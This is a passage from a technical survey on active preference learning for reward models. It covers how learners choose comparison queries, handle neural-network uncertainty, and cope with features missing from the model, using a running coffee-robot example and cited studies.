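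The learner can sometimes propose the features itself. In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 propose ten features of news articles and rank them by likely importance. A Bayesian learner then chose comparisons in which each option had two of these features. In tests with about 40 people per method, answers to these comparisons predicted people's choices of articles better than answers to comparisons that GPT-4 chose by itself. When GPT-4 also predicted the choices, answers to open-ended questions worked far better than answers to either kind of comparison. But the full method, in which the Bayesian learner both chooses the comparisons and makes the predictions, outperformed existing methods that relied on a language model alone. How the learner uses the answers therefore matters as well as what it asks. These results may not hold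 for current language models.

A system can also learn what a word means from other people. Biyik, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Elicitation with Soft Attributes in Interactive Recommendation*, use the tags that viewers give films to estimate what "funny" means, then ask whether someone would like a funnier film than the ones shown. Since the tags are sparse and inconsistent, the system also tracks its uncertainty about the meaning. In simulations, this improved the ranking of its recommendations by 10–15% compared with treating the estimated meaning as certain.

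The same simulations covered the case where people can name only some of what they care about. The items had 25 underlying attributes, but only five had tags. Questions about the tagged attributes worked about as well as other questions at first, but soon stopped helping. The best results came from asking people to choose an item and then say whether they wanted more or less of one attribute, because the choice could also reflect the 20 untagged attributes.

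## Choosing comparisons when the directions are learned by a neural network

People who can't name what they care about can still compare two options, and a neural network can be trained on their answers. The network takes raw inputs, such as the position of every joint or the text of a reply, and learns combinations of them to use as reward directions. These directions have no names, and there can be thousands of them. Choosing questions by information gain still requires tracking the uncertainty about each one, which takes a lot of computation in a large network.

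### Rewards as curves

An earlier way to avoid hand-made directions was to drop the weighted sum. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, model the reward as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole curves. The rewards of any set of options follow a joint bell curve, and options with similar features have similar rewards. Apart from a term that fixes one reference option's reward at zero, the covariance between two options' rewards is

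exp(−θ |φ − φ′|²)

where θ controls how quickly the similarity fades. An answer about two routes therefore changes the learner's beliefs about similar routes and has almost no effect on very different ones. The reward can also rise and then fall as a feature increases, which a weighted sum of the same features cannot express.

Bıyık and colleagues had a Fetch robot learn a version of mini-golf in which it could vary only the speed and angle of its shot. Ten people each assigned scores to eight targets and then compared pairs of shots. If the reward is a weighted sum of speed and angle, the best shot is always at an extreme, so the robot can never learn to aim for a target in the middle. After 15 chosen questions, the curve model predicted 74% of people's answers to random test questions, and people rated its final shots 6.9 out of 9. The weighted sum, also trained on chosen questions, predicted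 62% of answers, and its shots were rated 3.4. The curve model trained on random questions also predicted 62%, and its shots were rated 5.1.

This flexibility is practical only with a few features. If each feature has three distinct levels, the robot has 9 regions to learn about with two features and 6,561 with eight. The calculations also become more demanding with more features, and a designer still has to choose the features. For example, the mini-golf robot didn't need to be given the target locations, but a designer had decided that speed and angle were enough to describe a shot.

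### A small subspace inside a large network

A neural network can take many more inputs, but it has too many parameters for the learner to track uncertainty about all of them. The robot experiments in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* use a network with two hidden layers of 64 units each. With 17 inputs, such a network has about 5,400 parameters, and their covariance matrix would have about 29 million entries.

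The paper's method, PreferenceEKF, tracks uncertainty in only 200 directions. It writes the network's parameters θ as

θ = Az + θ*

Here θ* is a fixed starting point, z is a list of 200 numbers, and the fixed matrix A converts a change in z into a change in all the parameters. The learner keeps a Gaussian distribution over z, whose covariance matrix has only 40,000 entries.

To construct A, the learner first trains the whole network on eight answered questions for 420 small steps. It discards the parameters from the first 20 steps and saves them at every second step after that, which leaves 200 snapshots. A singular value decomposition then finds the directions in which the snapshots vary most, and these become the columns of A. The final snapshot becomes θ*.

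To choose a question, the learner draws 100 values of z from its bell curve and converts each into a complete network. It then scores pairs of motions by information gain, using the same sample formula as for weighted sums. After the answer, it updates the bell curve with an extended Kalman filter, a standard engineering method for tracking a hidden quantity through noisy measurements. The filter treats the predicted probability p as if it changed in a straight line with z. For a single answer, with Σ as the covariance of z, the update is

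H = p(1 − p) × (slope of A's reward − slope of B's reward)

S = H Σ Hᵀ + V

K = Σ Hᵀ / S

mean_new = mean_old + K (y − p)

Σ_new = Σ_old − K S Kᵀ

The slopes measure how each option's reward changes with z. The fixed number V represents noise in the answer, and y is 1 if the person picks A and 0 otherwise. The filter adds a little uncertainty before each update so that new answers can always change its estimate.

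With a weighted sum, the difference in slopes is Δφ, so the coffee robot can use the same formulas. Suppose its belief about the person's weight has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the person picks a route one unit farther away. With the paper's V of 0.07, the mean rises to 0.94 and the variance falls to 0.53. The precision update described earlier would give a mean of 0.40 and a variance of 0.80. The filter reacts more strongly because V is smaller than the variance of an evenly balanced answer, which is 0.25. The paper reports that the method is sensitive to these noise settings, and that a small V combined with a wide prior leads to overfitting.

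### Better learning, but little gain from choosing

The main experiments used 12 tasks from D4RL, a public collection of recorded behaviour that includes simulated walking robots, a hand twirling a pen and a ball moving through mazes. Simulated users answered 60 questions and got roughly 5–15% of them wrong. The four rival methods were an ensemble of five networks, dropout (which switches off random parts of one network), a Laplace approximation (a bell curve fitted around the trained network) and a sampler that tracked uncertainty only in the last layer.

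All the methods chose questions by information gain, and the paper scored each on how quickly it learned to predict new answers. PreferenceEKF clearly beat the ensemble, dropout and the Laplace approximation, and did about as well as the last-layer sampler. It took 12 minutes per run, compared with about 780 for the sampler. PreferenceEKF is faster partly because it uses each answer once and then discards it, while the other methods retrained on every answer so far. When the researchers cut the other methods' computation to match PreferenceEKF's, the three that rely on ordinary gradient training failed to learn.

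The results provide much weaker evidence that choosing the questions helps. The ensemble learned substantially faster with chosen questions than with random ones, but PreferenceEKF improved by only 0.01 on the paper's scale, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). Most of PreferenceEKF's advantage therefore came from how it learned from answers. With labels from real people, no method predicted the answers well, and choosing the questions did not improve any method's predictions. The paper suggests that the labels mixed the preferences of different people, which a single bell curve cannot represent.

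PreferenceEKF can also fill A with random numbers instead of training snapshots. On the one task that compared the two, snapshots worked better in small subspaces, but random directions matched or beat them as the subspace grew. Random directions also remove the need for warm-up data. In a test across all 12 tasks in which no method had any initial answers, PreferenceEKF with random directions still outperformed the other four methods.

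Restricting updates to a random subspace makes weights change together in arbitrary ways. Suppose the coffee robot can change its laptop and person weights only along the direction (0.8, 0.6). If an answer about the laptop raises the laptop's weight by 0.4, it also raises the person's weight by 0.3, even though the answer gave no evidence about the person. This does less harm in a large network, because many different sets of parameters give nearly the same rewards.

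### Coverage and moderate differences

Reward models for language models can have billions of parameters, but their last step is usually a weighted sum of features that the earlier layers have computed. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, treat those last-layer features as if a designer had supplied them. Write ΔΦ for the difference between two replies' last-layer features. The Fisher information of a set of comparisons is then

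F = Σ p(1 − p) ΔΦ ΔΦᵀ

The matrix F is the precision that the answers add in the bell-curve update. A D-optimal design, from classical statistics, chooses the set of comparisons that maximises the determinant of F. If the learner first adds the precision from its earlier data or prior to F, then under the bell-curve approximation this choice minimises the volume of the region of plausible weights, and so maximises the information gain of the whole set.

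The determinant is larger when the questions cover different directions. In the earlier example where the laptop and person distances always changed together, ten questions gave a precision matrix with a determinant of 6. Splitting the questions evenly between pairs in which both distances change together and pairs in which one increases as the other decreases would raise the determinant to 12.25, adding about half a bit of information.

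The factor p(1 − p) limits how far apart the options should be. Suppose a feature's estimated weight is about 1 and two replies differ by s units in that feature alone. Comparing them adds precision of s² p(1 − p), which is 0.20 for s = 1, peaks at 0.44 near s = 2.4, and falls to 0.09 for s = 6. At the peak, the person picks the better reply about 92% of the time. With a larger difference, the answer is too predictable to reveal much about the exact weight. If the estimated weight is zero, p stays at one half and a larger difference is always better.

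Shen and colleagues compared eight ways to choose pairs, using replies from three language models to prompts from two datasets. They used existing reward models instead of human judges. They then tested the learned reward models on ranking 500 replies to each test prompt and picking the best. The D-optimal rule, with or without earlier data, generally gave the best and most stable results. Choosing the pairs with the most uncertain answers or the largest predicted difference worked less well.

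Smaller batches also helped the D-optimal rules. Finding the exact best set of several hundred pairs is intractable, so the rules score each pair by how much the determinant would change if that pair had slightly more weight in the whole pool. Two nearly identical pairs get nearly the same score, so both can enter the same batch even though the second adds little. Retraining more often, after smaller batches, limits this redundancy.

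All the methods improved when the judges could compare replies to different prompts. Such comparisons link the reward scales of different kinds of text, which comparing poems only with poems and recipes only with recipes can't do. However, a person may not be able to make these comparisons reliably.

### Asking only about undecided pairs

A D-optimal learner wants accurate weights, but a reward model often needs only to know which reply is better. PreferenceEKF's log-likelihood scores also depend on how confident its predictions are, whereas *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* focuses on the direction of each preference. Its greedy rule computes a confidence interval for each pair's reward difference and chooses the pair with the highest

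score = half the interval's width − |estimated reward difference|

A positive score means that the interval includes zero, so the learner doesn't yet know which reply is better.

Suppose one pair has an interval from 0.5 to 2.5 and another has an interval from −0.3 to 0.5. The learner already knows which reply is preferred in the first pair. That pair scores −0.5, and the second scores 0.3. A rule that multiplies p(1 − p) by the square of the half-width, as D-optimal designs roughly do, gives the first pair a value nearly four times as high as the second.

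The paper gives an extreme case with d separate directions, where one weight is a small ε and the rest are 1. A rule based only on interval width needs on the order of d/ε² answers, because it keeps selecting queries about directions whose sign is already known. The greedy rule needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 directions and ε = 0.1, these are 10,000 and 200 answers, ignoring constants and logarithms.

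The advantage was smaller on the Anthropic HH dataset, which contains real human preferences. The researchers kept a language model's features fixed and trained only a weighted sum of them. The greedy rule had the best accuracy overall. D-optimal selection did well early but improved slowly after that. Plain uncertainty sampling, which picks the pair whose estimated reward difference is closest to zero, started slowly but finished about level with the greedy rule.

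However, uncertainty sampling did badly on a synthetic problem. Forty of the 100 pairs had small reward differences and shared one direction apart from the true reward's. The method kept choosing those pairs, so its estimates for many of the other 60 remained imprecise. A simple rule can therefore work well when the close pairs happen to cover many directions, which is not guaranteed.

### When a wide gap works better

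Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, reach a different conclusion about how far apart the options should be. For each prompt, 30 language models write replies, an ensemble predicts each reply's reward and its uncertainty, and a selection rule picks two replies for a language-model judge. The researchers use the resulting pairs to train a reward model and, separately, to fine-tune a language model by direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the model to favour the preferred replies without a separate reward model.

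The paper proposes two rules for finding pairs of replies with large differences in quality. DRTS draws two reward functions from the learner's beliefs and picks the best reply under one and the worst under the other. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest difference under optimistic assumptions. The paper compares these rules with three existing methods designed mainly to find the best reply through comparisons, and with several simple baselines. The table shows the improvement over the starting model, which scored 0.506 on average across four fine-tuning benchmarks and 0.290 on a reward-model benchmark.

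| Rule for choosing the pair | Gain after fine-tuning | Gain for the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax (most uncertain comparison) | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| DTS (likely best replies) | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB (strong reply and close rival) | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| DRTS | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| DeltaQwen (no judge) | 0.137 | 0.100 |

In fine-tuning, random pairs beat all three existing methods. For the reward model, InfoMax's lead over random pairs was just below the 0.02 that Melikidze and colleagues treat as meaningful. DeltaQwen, which had the highest fine-tuning score, uses no queries. It pairs a reply from a large Qwen model with one from a small Qwen model and treats the large model's reply as better.

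DeltaQwen's pairs produced a poor reward model, though, and its advantage largely disappeared with two other fine-tuning algorithms. Random pairs did much better with those algorithms, but only with large datasets. DRTS and DeltaUCB were more consistent across tasks. With DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 of their pairs gave better results than 60,000 random ones.

The fine-tuning results are consistent with the case for moderate differences. In fine-tuning, the model learns from the replies themselves, so contrasting a strong reply with a weak one can be useful even if the judge's answer is predictable. The reward-model results are harder to reconcile with that case. Shen and colleagues ranked many replies from the same language model, whereas the 30 models here differed greatly in size and quality. The judge also scored each reply separately instead of comparing two directly, so the Bradley–Terry model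 of noise may not apply. Neither study shows which differences would be best with human judges.

### Learning the directions from other people

The methods so far learn directions for one reward, but people who want different things may still judge options by similar features. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) learn J base rewards from many users and describe each user by J coefficients, one for each base reward. Each user's reward is a weighted sum of features, like the coffee robot's, but a neural network computes the features and has learned them from other people's choices.

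Learning the coefficients and the network's scores together is unstable, because the network can offset a change in the coefficients by changing its scores. The researchers therefore arrange the answers in a table, with a row for each user and a column for each pair of replies. They get starting values from a singular value decomposition of the table, then train further to fit the answers better, with a penalty on large coefficients. Many different mixtures of the base rewards still fit equally well, so a base reward need not match an idea that people would name. GPT-4 could still label some base rewards, for example as informal versus formal, when given their highest- and lowest-scoring replies.

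For a new user, the base rewards stay fixed and the learner estimates only J coefficients. For each query, it selects the pair whose reward difference has the largest variance given the user's answers so far. It can also find the most uncertain direction and steer a language model to write two replies on opposite sides of it, instead of searching a list of existing pairs.

In tests with simulated users, 15 chosen questions worked as well as more than 40 random ones. With 40 answers per user, adding base rewards beyond about six helped little. Another test compared the method with instructions people had written about how they wanted a chatbot to behave. A language-model judge preferred replies based on those instructions to ordinary replies 62% of the time, and preferred replies based on five comparisons to ordinary replies 77% of the time. A few comparisons can therefore capture preferences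 that people leave out of their own descriptions, although the answers were partly synthetic.

Shenfeld and colleagues then recruited 28 volunteers. Each compared 30 pairs of replies without knowing that the first 15 were for learning and the last 15 for testing. In the test, they chose between an ordinary GPT-4o reply and one adjusted to their estimated preferences. They preferred the adjusted reply 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%. Some of what the base rewards captured therefore applied to real people, even though the rewards had come entirely from simulated users. The test with volunteers didn't compare chosen questions with random ones, so the evidence that choosing questions helps comes only from the simulations.

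Shenfeld and colleagues use uncertainty to choose questions but then act on a single estimate of the user's coefficients. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, instead represent each user by a normal distribution in a space of preferences shared by all users. Answers that the model estimates to be more reliable have more influence on this distribution. The model computes the user's coefficients from how close the distribution is to each base preference, and training gives less weight to uncertain rewards. Lee, Kweon and colleagues report better predictions than earlier methods on three benchmarks, but they don't use the uncertainty to choose questions.

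### Directions with no recorded uncertainty

All these neural-network methods can be certain about a direction simply because they don't represent it. In PreferenceEKF's approximation, the variance of the reward difference between two options is

gᵀ A Σ Aᵀ g

where g is the difference between the slopes of their rewards with respect to all the network's parameters. If that difference lies entirely outside the subspace, Aᵀg is zero. The learner then computes zero information gain for the pair, however little it knows about how the person would answer.

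Suppose the coffee robot learns a weighted sum and none of the eight warm-up pairs varied the distance from the person. Training on those pairs does not change the weight on that distance, so a subspace built from the changes has no direction for that weight. The robot will choose questions about other features. Even if someone makes it ask about the distance, K is zero and the answer does not change any of the weights.

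The same thing happens when two replies have identical last-layer features or identical base rewards. If a new user wants replies to admit uncertainty, but no base reward distinguishes replies that do from replies that don't, the learner can't detect a difference to ask about. Lee and colleagues' bell curves don't solve this, because they describe where a user lies among the shared preferences, not what those preferences omit. The problem also arises when the direction is present but underweighted. If the features register a difference at a tenth of its proper size, a question about it appears to carry only about a hundredth of the information.

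A Gaussian process represents uncertainty about unexplored regions, but only within the features its designer chose. Random questions don't depend on the learner's uncertainty estimate, so they sometimes vary a direction that the estimate leaves out. This may be one reason they do well in some of these experiments. Melikidze and colleagues suggest that diverse pairs matter more than large quality differences when training a reward model.

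An answer about an omitted direction helps only if the learner can change its features. Shen and colleagues retrain their whole reward network after every batch, so its last-layer features can change to capture the direction if the network's inputs contain the relevant information. PreferenceEKF's subspace stays fixed while a person answers, as do the base rewards used by Shenfeld and colleagues, so both methods would need a way to add a new feature.

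## When the reward depends on a feature the learner does not have

A missing feature is the hardest of the four kinds of unknown dimension because the learner may never find a reason to add it. The learner can be uncertain about the weight of an underspecified feature and choose queries to reduce that uncertainty. It has no weight for a missing feature, so it calculates no benefit from asking about it.

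### The question the learner never asks

Suppose the coffee robot's model contains only distance from the laptop. The person doesn't care about the laptop but puts a weight of 2 on distance from themselves. Two routes pass equally far from the laptop, but route A passes one unit farther from the person, so they pick A 88% of the time. The robot computes Δφ = 0 for the two routes, so it calculates that asking the person to choose between them would have zero information gain.

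Asking anyway would not help by itself, because every candidate gives the answer the same probability. Even if the person picked A ten times in a row, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand trials, the robot's beliefs about the laptop would not change. Bayes' rule only compares the candidates with one another, so the update would not show whether any of them describes the person well.

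Volume removal would ask this question, just as it would ask about two identical routes, but the update would still ignore the answer.

Merker and colleagues deliberately create a similar blind spot by adding explanations to their queries. In their model, a pair that agrees on the features named in the explanation "produces no information at all". Their robot can make the other features count again by changing the explanation, but a robot cannot do this for a feature it lacks.

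### Ten answers that favour the wrong weight

The robot can also become confident in the wrong reward. It still models only the laptop and gives equal probability to weights of 0 and 2. The true weights are 0 for the laptop and 2 for the person. The person sits beside the laptop, so in every pair route A is one unit farther from both than route B.

The person picks A 88% of the time. A laptop weight of 2 predicts this rate, while the correct weight of 0 predicts 50%. Each answer multiplies the odds in favour of the wrong weight by a geometric mean of 1.39, so ten answers multiply them by about 26. The most likely result of ten answers, nine choices of A and one of B, gives odds of 39 to 1, but eight and two give only 5 to 1. Twenty answers typically take the odds past 700 to 1.

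If the model included both distances, the learner would detect that it had learned only their combined effect, as with any features that always change together. With one distance missing, the learner attributes the whole effect to the distance from the laptop, and the robot's predictions are so accurate that they don't reveal the error.

A pair that separates the distances would expose the mistake. If route A is one unit farther from the person and one unit nearer to the laptop, the person still picks A 88% of the time, while a laptop weight of 2 predicts 12%. Three such answers typically cancel the ten earlier ones. But in the robot's model, this pair is the mirror image of the earlier ones and has the same information gain, so the robot will choose it only by chance. The odds keep moving towards the wrong weight if fewer than about 21% of the pairs separate the distances.

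If half of them do, the robot correctly learns a laptop weight of 0, but it then infers that the person chooses at random.

A policy trained on a learned reward can fail when the reward model lacks a feature that the preferences depend on. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) includes a simulated robot that feeds a person with a spoon. The policy succeeded 97% of the time when the reward model's input included everything the preferences depended on, and 4% of the time when the input included only part of this. A model with no information about the food learned to reward bringing the spoon close to the mouth, and the robot spilled the food on the way.

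The model trained without the hidden features also gave more weight to the relevant features it still had, and it gave weight to a joint angle and two components of the robot's action that do not affect the true reward. Reinforcement learning on the true reward still worked with the same features hidden, so the failure came from learning the reward. The example of the coffee robot and the laptop is a simple case of the same effect.

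### Noticing that no candidate fits

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* proposes that the robot learn the weights and, at the same time, how well its model explains the person. The robot estimates situational confidence, a number β that measures how closely the person's behaviour follows the best available reward. A version for pairwise comparisons would multiply the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry formula by β, as Xing's attention factor does.

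The robot keeps a joint belief over w and β, with w fixed at length 1 so that β has a consistent meaning. If some w explains the answers well, belief moves to that w and a high β. If none does, belief moves to values of β near zero, where every w predicts an even split. The answers then don't favour any w over another, so the belief about w stays close to the prior. A low β can also prompt the robot to stop and ask for clarification.

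For physical corrections, the researchers estimate β from how efficiently the person pushes the robot:

β = k / (2λ (|u|² − |u*|²))

Here u is the person's push, u* is the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ is the assumed penalty for effort. Someone who wants the cup lower pushes it straight down, so u is close to u* and β is high. Someone who twists the cup upright may also lower it slightly, but twisting is a wasteful way to lower a cup, so the robot infers that they probably wanted something else.

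Twelve people corrected a real robot arm in tasks where the feature they wanted to change was in the robot's model or missing from it. When the feature was missing, the robot's behaviour had significantly smaller errors when it estimated β than when it assumed a fixed value. When the feature was present, the two methods did equally well. People also noticed less unintended learning when the robot estimated β, but did not rate it as better at completing the task. That makes sense, because ignoring a correction prevents the robot from learning something false but doesn't teach it what the person wanted.

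The study didn't test comparisons, which give the robot less information than pushes because they show only which option the person chose, without the direction and effort of a push. In the ten-answer example, a positive laptop weight with β = 2 explains the answers perfectly, so the robot would be confident and wrong. If half of the ten pairs separated the two distances, β = 0 would typically be favored over that explanation by more than 75 to 1. The warning therefore depends on the robot having asked varied questions, and the researchers call for more work on how to obtain diverse input.

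A low β is also ambiguous, because the person may care about a missing feature or may be answering carelessly. A more flexible model makes the signal even weaker, because some reward will roughly fit almost any short record of answers, and the model treats the remaining errors as noise.

### Having the person demonstrate the feature

When the robot suspects that a feature is missing, it can ask a person to teach that feature. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, the person does this by providing feature traces. To teach horizontal distance from a laptop, they place the robot's arm directly above the laptop and move it steadily away until they are comfortable with the distance. The method assumes that the feature is strongest at the start of the trace and never increases along it. A trace with ten positions therefore gives 45 ordered pairs, and the robot trains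 a neural network to reproduce the order.

Non-experts managed to teach useful features this way in an online study with a simulated arm. However, the advantage over a network trained directly on demonstrations was less clear for rewards built from their features than for rewards built from more carefully taught features. The person also has to know which feature is missing and be able to demonstrate it. The researchers expect some features, such as slowing down near objects, to be harder to teach than a distance.

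A trace can also be ambiguous, since moving the arm away from a laptop may move it away from a nearby cup too. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, address this by holding the robot's motion fixed while the person moves an object. When they taught a robot to avoid a laptop next to a harmless cup, none of their models learned from robot movements which object mattered. When they moved only the laptop, a model that describes each object's position relative to the robot's hand learned a feature close to the correct one. Two models that were more flexible learned to avoid too wide an area.

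The researchers made all the traces themselves, so the results don't show how well ordinary users would do. They also chose by hand which object properties to give the models.

The same idea could work for comparisons. The coffee robot could show one route twice, with the person in the same place and the laptop in a different place each time. Someone who doesn't care about the laptop would choose each version equally often, and about eight such answers would typically cancel the ten misleading ones. This requires the person answering to judge only the route and have no opinion about where the laptop should stand.

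### Training an extra feature on the answers

People's choices depend on the missing feature even when they cannot demonstrate or name it. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) use those choices to train a new feature and add it to the weighted sum of features the designer supplied.

A small neural network computes the new feature from the raw state. Training adjusts the network and all the weights together, so that the total reward predicts the person's answers. The new feature therefore has to account for whatever the original features leave unexplained.

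Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 queries about simulated driving. The first 70 trained the network and the other 30 helped select the best of 40 training runs. On 75 separate test queries, the extra feature improved accuracy for 14 of the 15 people, by 2% to 21%. The exception was the person whose answers the original features already predicted best. With the original features alone, the best trajectory was almost the same for nearly everyone. With the extra feature, the trajectories differed from person to person, and all of them stayed on the road and avoided collisions except the one for the person whose accuracy did not improve.

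This is good evidence that ordinary comparisons contain information about features outside the model. However, the new features mostly combined heading, speed and distance from the other car, which the original features already covered in some form. So some of the improvement may have come from describing these properties more accurately rather than from finding new ones.

The network is also limited to the information in its inputs. It initially received the distance to the other car but not whether that car was ahead or behind, so it could not represent a preference for being in front. After the researchers added an input that distinguished these cases, the feature for one participant showed this preference. If the coffee robot's data doesn't record where the person sits, training on old answers cannot produce a feature for distance from that person.

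The questions were also limited because the learner chose them using only the original features. It picked two probable but different weight vectors for those features and showed the best trajectory under each, so anything the features omitted differed between the two trajectories only by chance. Katz and colleagues trained the network after all the questions had been asked, and left to future work a learner that alternates between asking questions and improving its features.

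### Allowing for a wrong model

Another approach leaves the list of features alone and has the learner put less trust in its model. Statisticians have developed several such methods for choosing experiments. Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, replace the probability of an answer in Bayes' rule with a loss, which measures how badly each candidate explains it:

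new belief in w ∝ old belief in w × exp(−ω × loss of w)

Ordinary Bayesian updating uses the negative log-probability of the answer as the loss and sets ω to 1. Keeping that loss and lowering ω raises each answer's probability to the power ω, so at ω = 0.6 ten answers count as six. Other losses give less influence to observations that look like outliers. The learner uses the same loss to choose questions, so it doesn't seek out data that it would then give little weight.

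One of their tests is close to preference learning. A simulated agent chose between two baskets of goods ten times, and the learner tried to infer its preferences. With ω = 0.6, the method had low error whether the model was correct, some answers were corrupted, or the assumed noise was wrong. The loss functions designed for outliers could not be used here because the model of the agent's answers is not differentiable.

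In the coffee example, setting ω to 0.6 reduces the typical odds after ten answers from 26:1 to 7:1, but after 17 answers the odds are back at 26:1. Trusting each answer less only delays the robot's false confidence, because the answers are consistently misleading rather than occasionally wrong.

In *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) derive a similar update by assuming a worst case. They imagine an opponent who can distort the relationship between the unknown quantities and the data, up to a fixed limit, to make the experiment as uninformative as possible. The learner chooses the experiment that remains most informative against this opponent. The safest update then uses the probability of the data raised to a power α between 0 and 1, and α is smaller when the learner allows for more distortion.

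In a simulated comparison of two variants of a product, where the results varied more than the model assumed, lowering α from 1 to 0.115 cut the average error from 0.106 to 0.071 and made the learner's stated confidence more accurate. But lowering α also slows learning. With α = 0.115, the coffee robot's ten answers would typically give odds of only 3 to 2 for the wrong weight, but if the laptop really did have a weight of 2, ten answers would favour the correct weight no more strongly.

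Neither method removes the blind spot. When every candidate predicts an even split, raising those predictions to a power leaves them equal, so both methods still calculate that the question is uninformative. The opponent in the maximin method can make a question less informative than the model predicts, but the robot's model already underestimates how informative this question is.

The analysis closest to a missing feature comes from Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*. In one experiment they fit a straight line to data from a curve, so the model lacks the squared term. They split the average squared prediction error into three parts:

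error = (best − truth)² + (learned − best)² + 2 × (best − truth) × (learned − best)

Here "best" is the prediction of the best model the learner could have, and "learned" is the prediction of the model it has fitted so far. If the best model's prediction is 0.3 too high for some input and the learned model's is 0.2 higher than that, the squared error is 0.25. If the learned model's prediction is instead 0.2 lower than the best model's, the errors partly cancel and the squared error is 0.01. Tang and colleagues call these effects amplification and de-amplification.

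They also prove an upper bound on the error, which grows with the largest ratio between how often a situation occurs in use and how often it occurs in training. If the coffee robot's user sits away from the laptop half the time, but only 5% of the queries show that arrangement, the largest ratio is at least 10. If no query shows it, the bound no longer limits the error.

The simpler rule multiplies information gain by a factor that favors questions resembling the situations the model will face. The full rule also includes a factor for de-amplification. Since the true function is unknown, the learner trains a second predictor that fits the same data as its current one but makes different predictions, and it favors questions on which the two differ.

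When the learner lacked the squared term, the simpler rule beat both ordinary information gain and random choice, and the full rule did best. The full rule also did best in simulated tasks of locating signal sources and timing blood samples. In those two tasks, though, its questions resembled future use less than any other method's did, so that resemblance can't explain its success.

When Barlas and colleagues tested the full rule on their version of the blood-sampling task, its error under a wrong model was so much higher than the other methods' that they left it off the main chart. The two groups measured error differently, so their results may not strictly conflict, but they make the rule hard to recommend for a new problem. The rule also multiplies information gain by its other factors, so a pair that is equal under the model still scores zero.

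The table shows the tests behind each remedy.

| Remedy | What was wrong or missing in the tests | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Situational confidence | A feature | Demonstrations and corrections from people |
| Feature traces | One or more features | Traces from researchers and users |
| Environment edits | A feature | Traces made by the researchers |
| Extra feature trained on answers | Whatever the designer's features left out | Comparisons from 15 people |
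| Generalised Bayesian updating | Corrupted data or wrong noise | Simulated measurements and choices |
| Maximin design | Noise larger or more extreme than assumed | Simulated measurements |
| Representative and de-amplifying questions | A squared term, among other errors | Simulated measurements |

Only Katz and colleagues tested a remedy for missing features on comparisons from real people, and their method was not used to choose the questions.

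### Spending some questions outside the model

If the model can't identify the questions that would reveal its missing features, some questions have to be chosen without it. Random pairs are the obvious choice, as they were for directions that a neural network's uncertainty estimate leaves out. The bound from Tang and colleagues supports using them, since it assumes every possible question has some chance of appearing in training.

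Answers to a few random questions won't correct the coffee robot if it simply adds them to its other answers. Suppose the two distances vary independently in the random pairs, so that half of those pairs separate the two distances. The robot would still drift towards the wrong laptop weight unless more than about 43% of all its questions were random.

Answers to random questions are more useful for testing the robot's model. A robot sure that the laptop weight is 2 expects to predict 88% of the person's choices. It does so on pairs where the distances change together, but it predicts only half correctly on random pairs. If its model were correct, it would have about a 0.4% chance of getting five or fewer right out of ten. The robot should record its prediction before each random question and track those results separately, since its success on the chosen questions would otherwise hide the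 problem.

The random pairs also need to vary the scene as well as the route. If the person sits beside the laptop in every scene, random routes across the desk will rarely separate the two distances. Random questions also usually reveal less about the weights the robot is already trying to learn. None of these studies tested a learner that reserves a fixed share of its questions for random pairs, so the best share is unknown. It seems sensible to use more random pairs at the start and whenever the robot begins working in a new place.

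A more targeted option is to ask about pairs that have equal reward under the model but differ in the raw data, such as two routes with the same feature values and very different arm positions. Without requiring a raw difference, the robot may choose two routes that really are identical.

Over many different pairs, a person will pick route A about half the time even if they care strongly about a missing feature, because the robot assigns the labels arbitrarily. To check whether the person is choosing by chance, the robot could repeat a pair later. Someone for whom the two routes differ in reward by 2 would give the same answer both times 79% of the time, compared with 50% for someone choosing by chance. But people may remember their earlier answer and repeat it just to be consistent.

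Letting people say "about equal" avoids the repetition. With the earlier threshold of δ = 1, ties are about half as common when two routes' rewards differ by 2 as when they are equal. About 24 answers would therefore typically give odds of 20 to 1 that the person sees a difference that the model leaves out. The robot needs to know δ for this to work, because someone who notices very small differences will rarely call any two routes equal.

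These pairs are also good training data for a new feature. Because the known features contribute nothing to the choice, a network like the one Katz and colleagues used would only have to learn the missing part of the reward. They didn't try this, but the answers to these questions, which standard methods reject, would be the most direct evidence about what to add.

### Rebuilding beliefs after adding a feature

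When the coffee robot finally gets a feature for distance from the person, its old belief about the laptop is still wrong. It reached that belief by crediting the laptop with choices that the new feature may explain, so it shouldn't keep the belief and simply attach a new weight. It should go back to the prior it had before the first question, calculate the new feature for every route it has shown, and apply Bayes' rule to all the old answers again:

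P(w | all answers) ∝ P(w) × product over old answers of P(answer | w, longer Δφ)

The table uses the run with nine choices of A and one of B, and assumes that each of the two weights is either 0 or 2, with all four combinations equally likely at the start. It compares re-scoring with keeping the old belief about the laptop's weight and giving the person's weight even odds.

| Laptop's weight | Person's weight | Belief after re-scoring | Belief if the robot keeps its old view of the laptop |
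|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0 | 41% | 49% |
| 0 | 2 | 41% | 1% |
| 2 | 2 | 17% | 49% |

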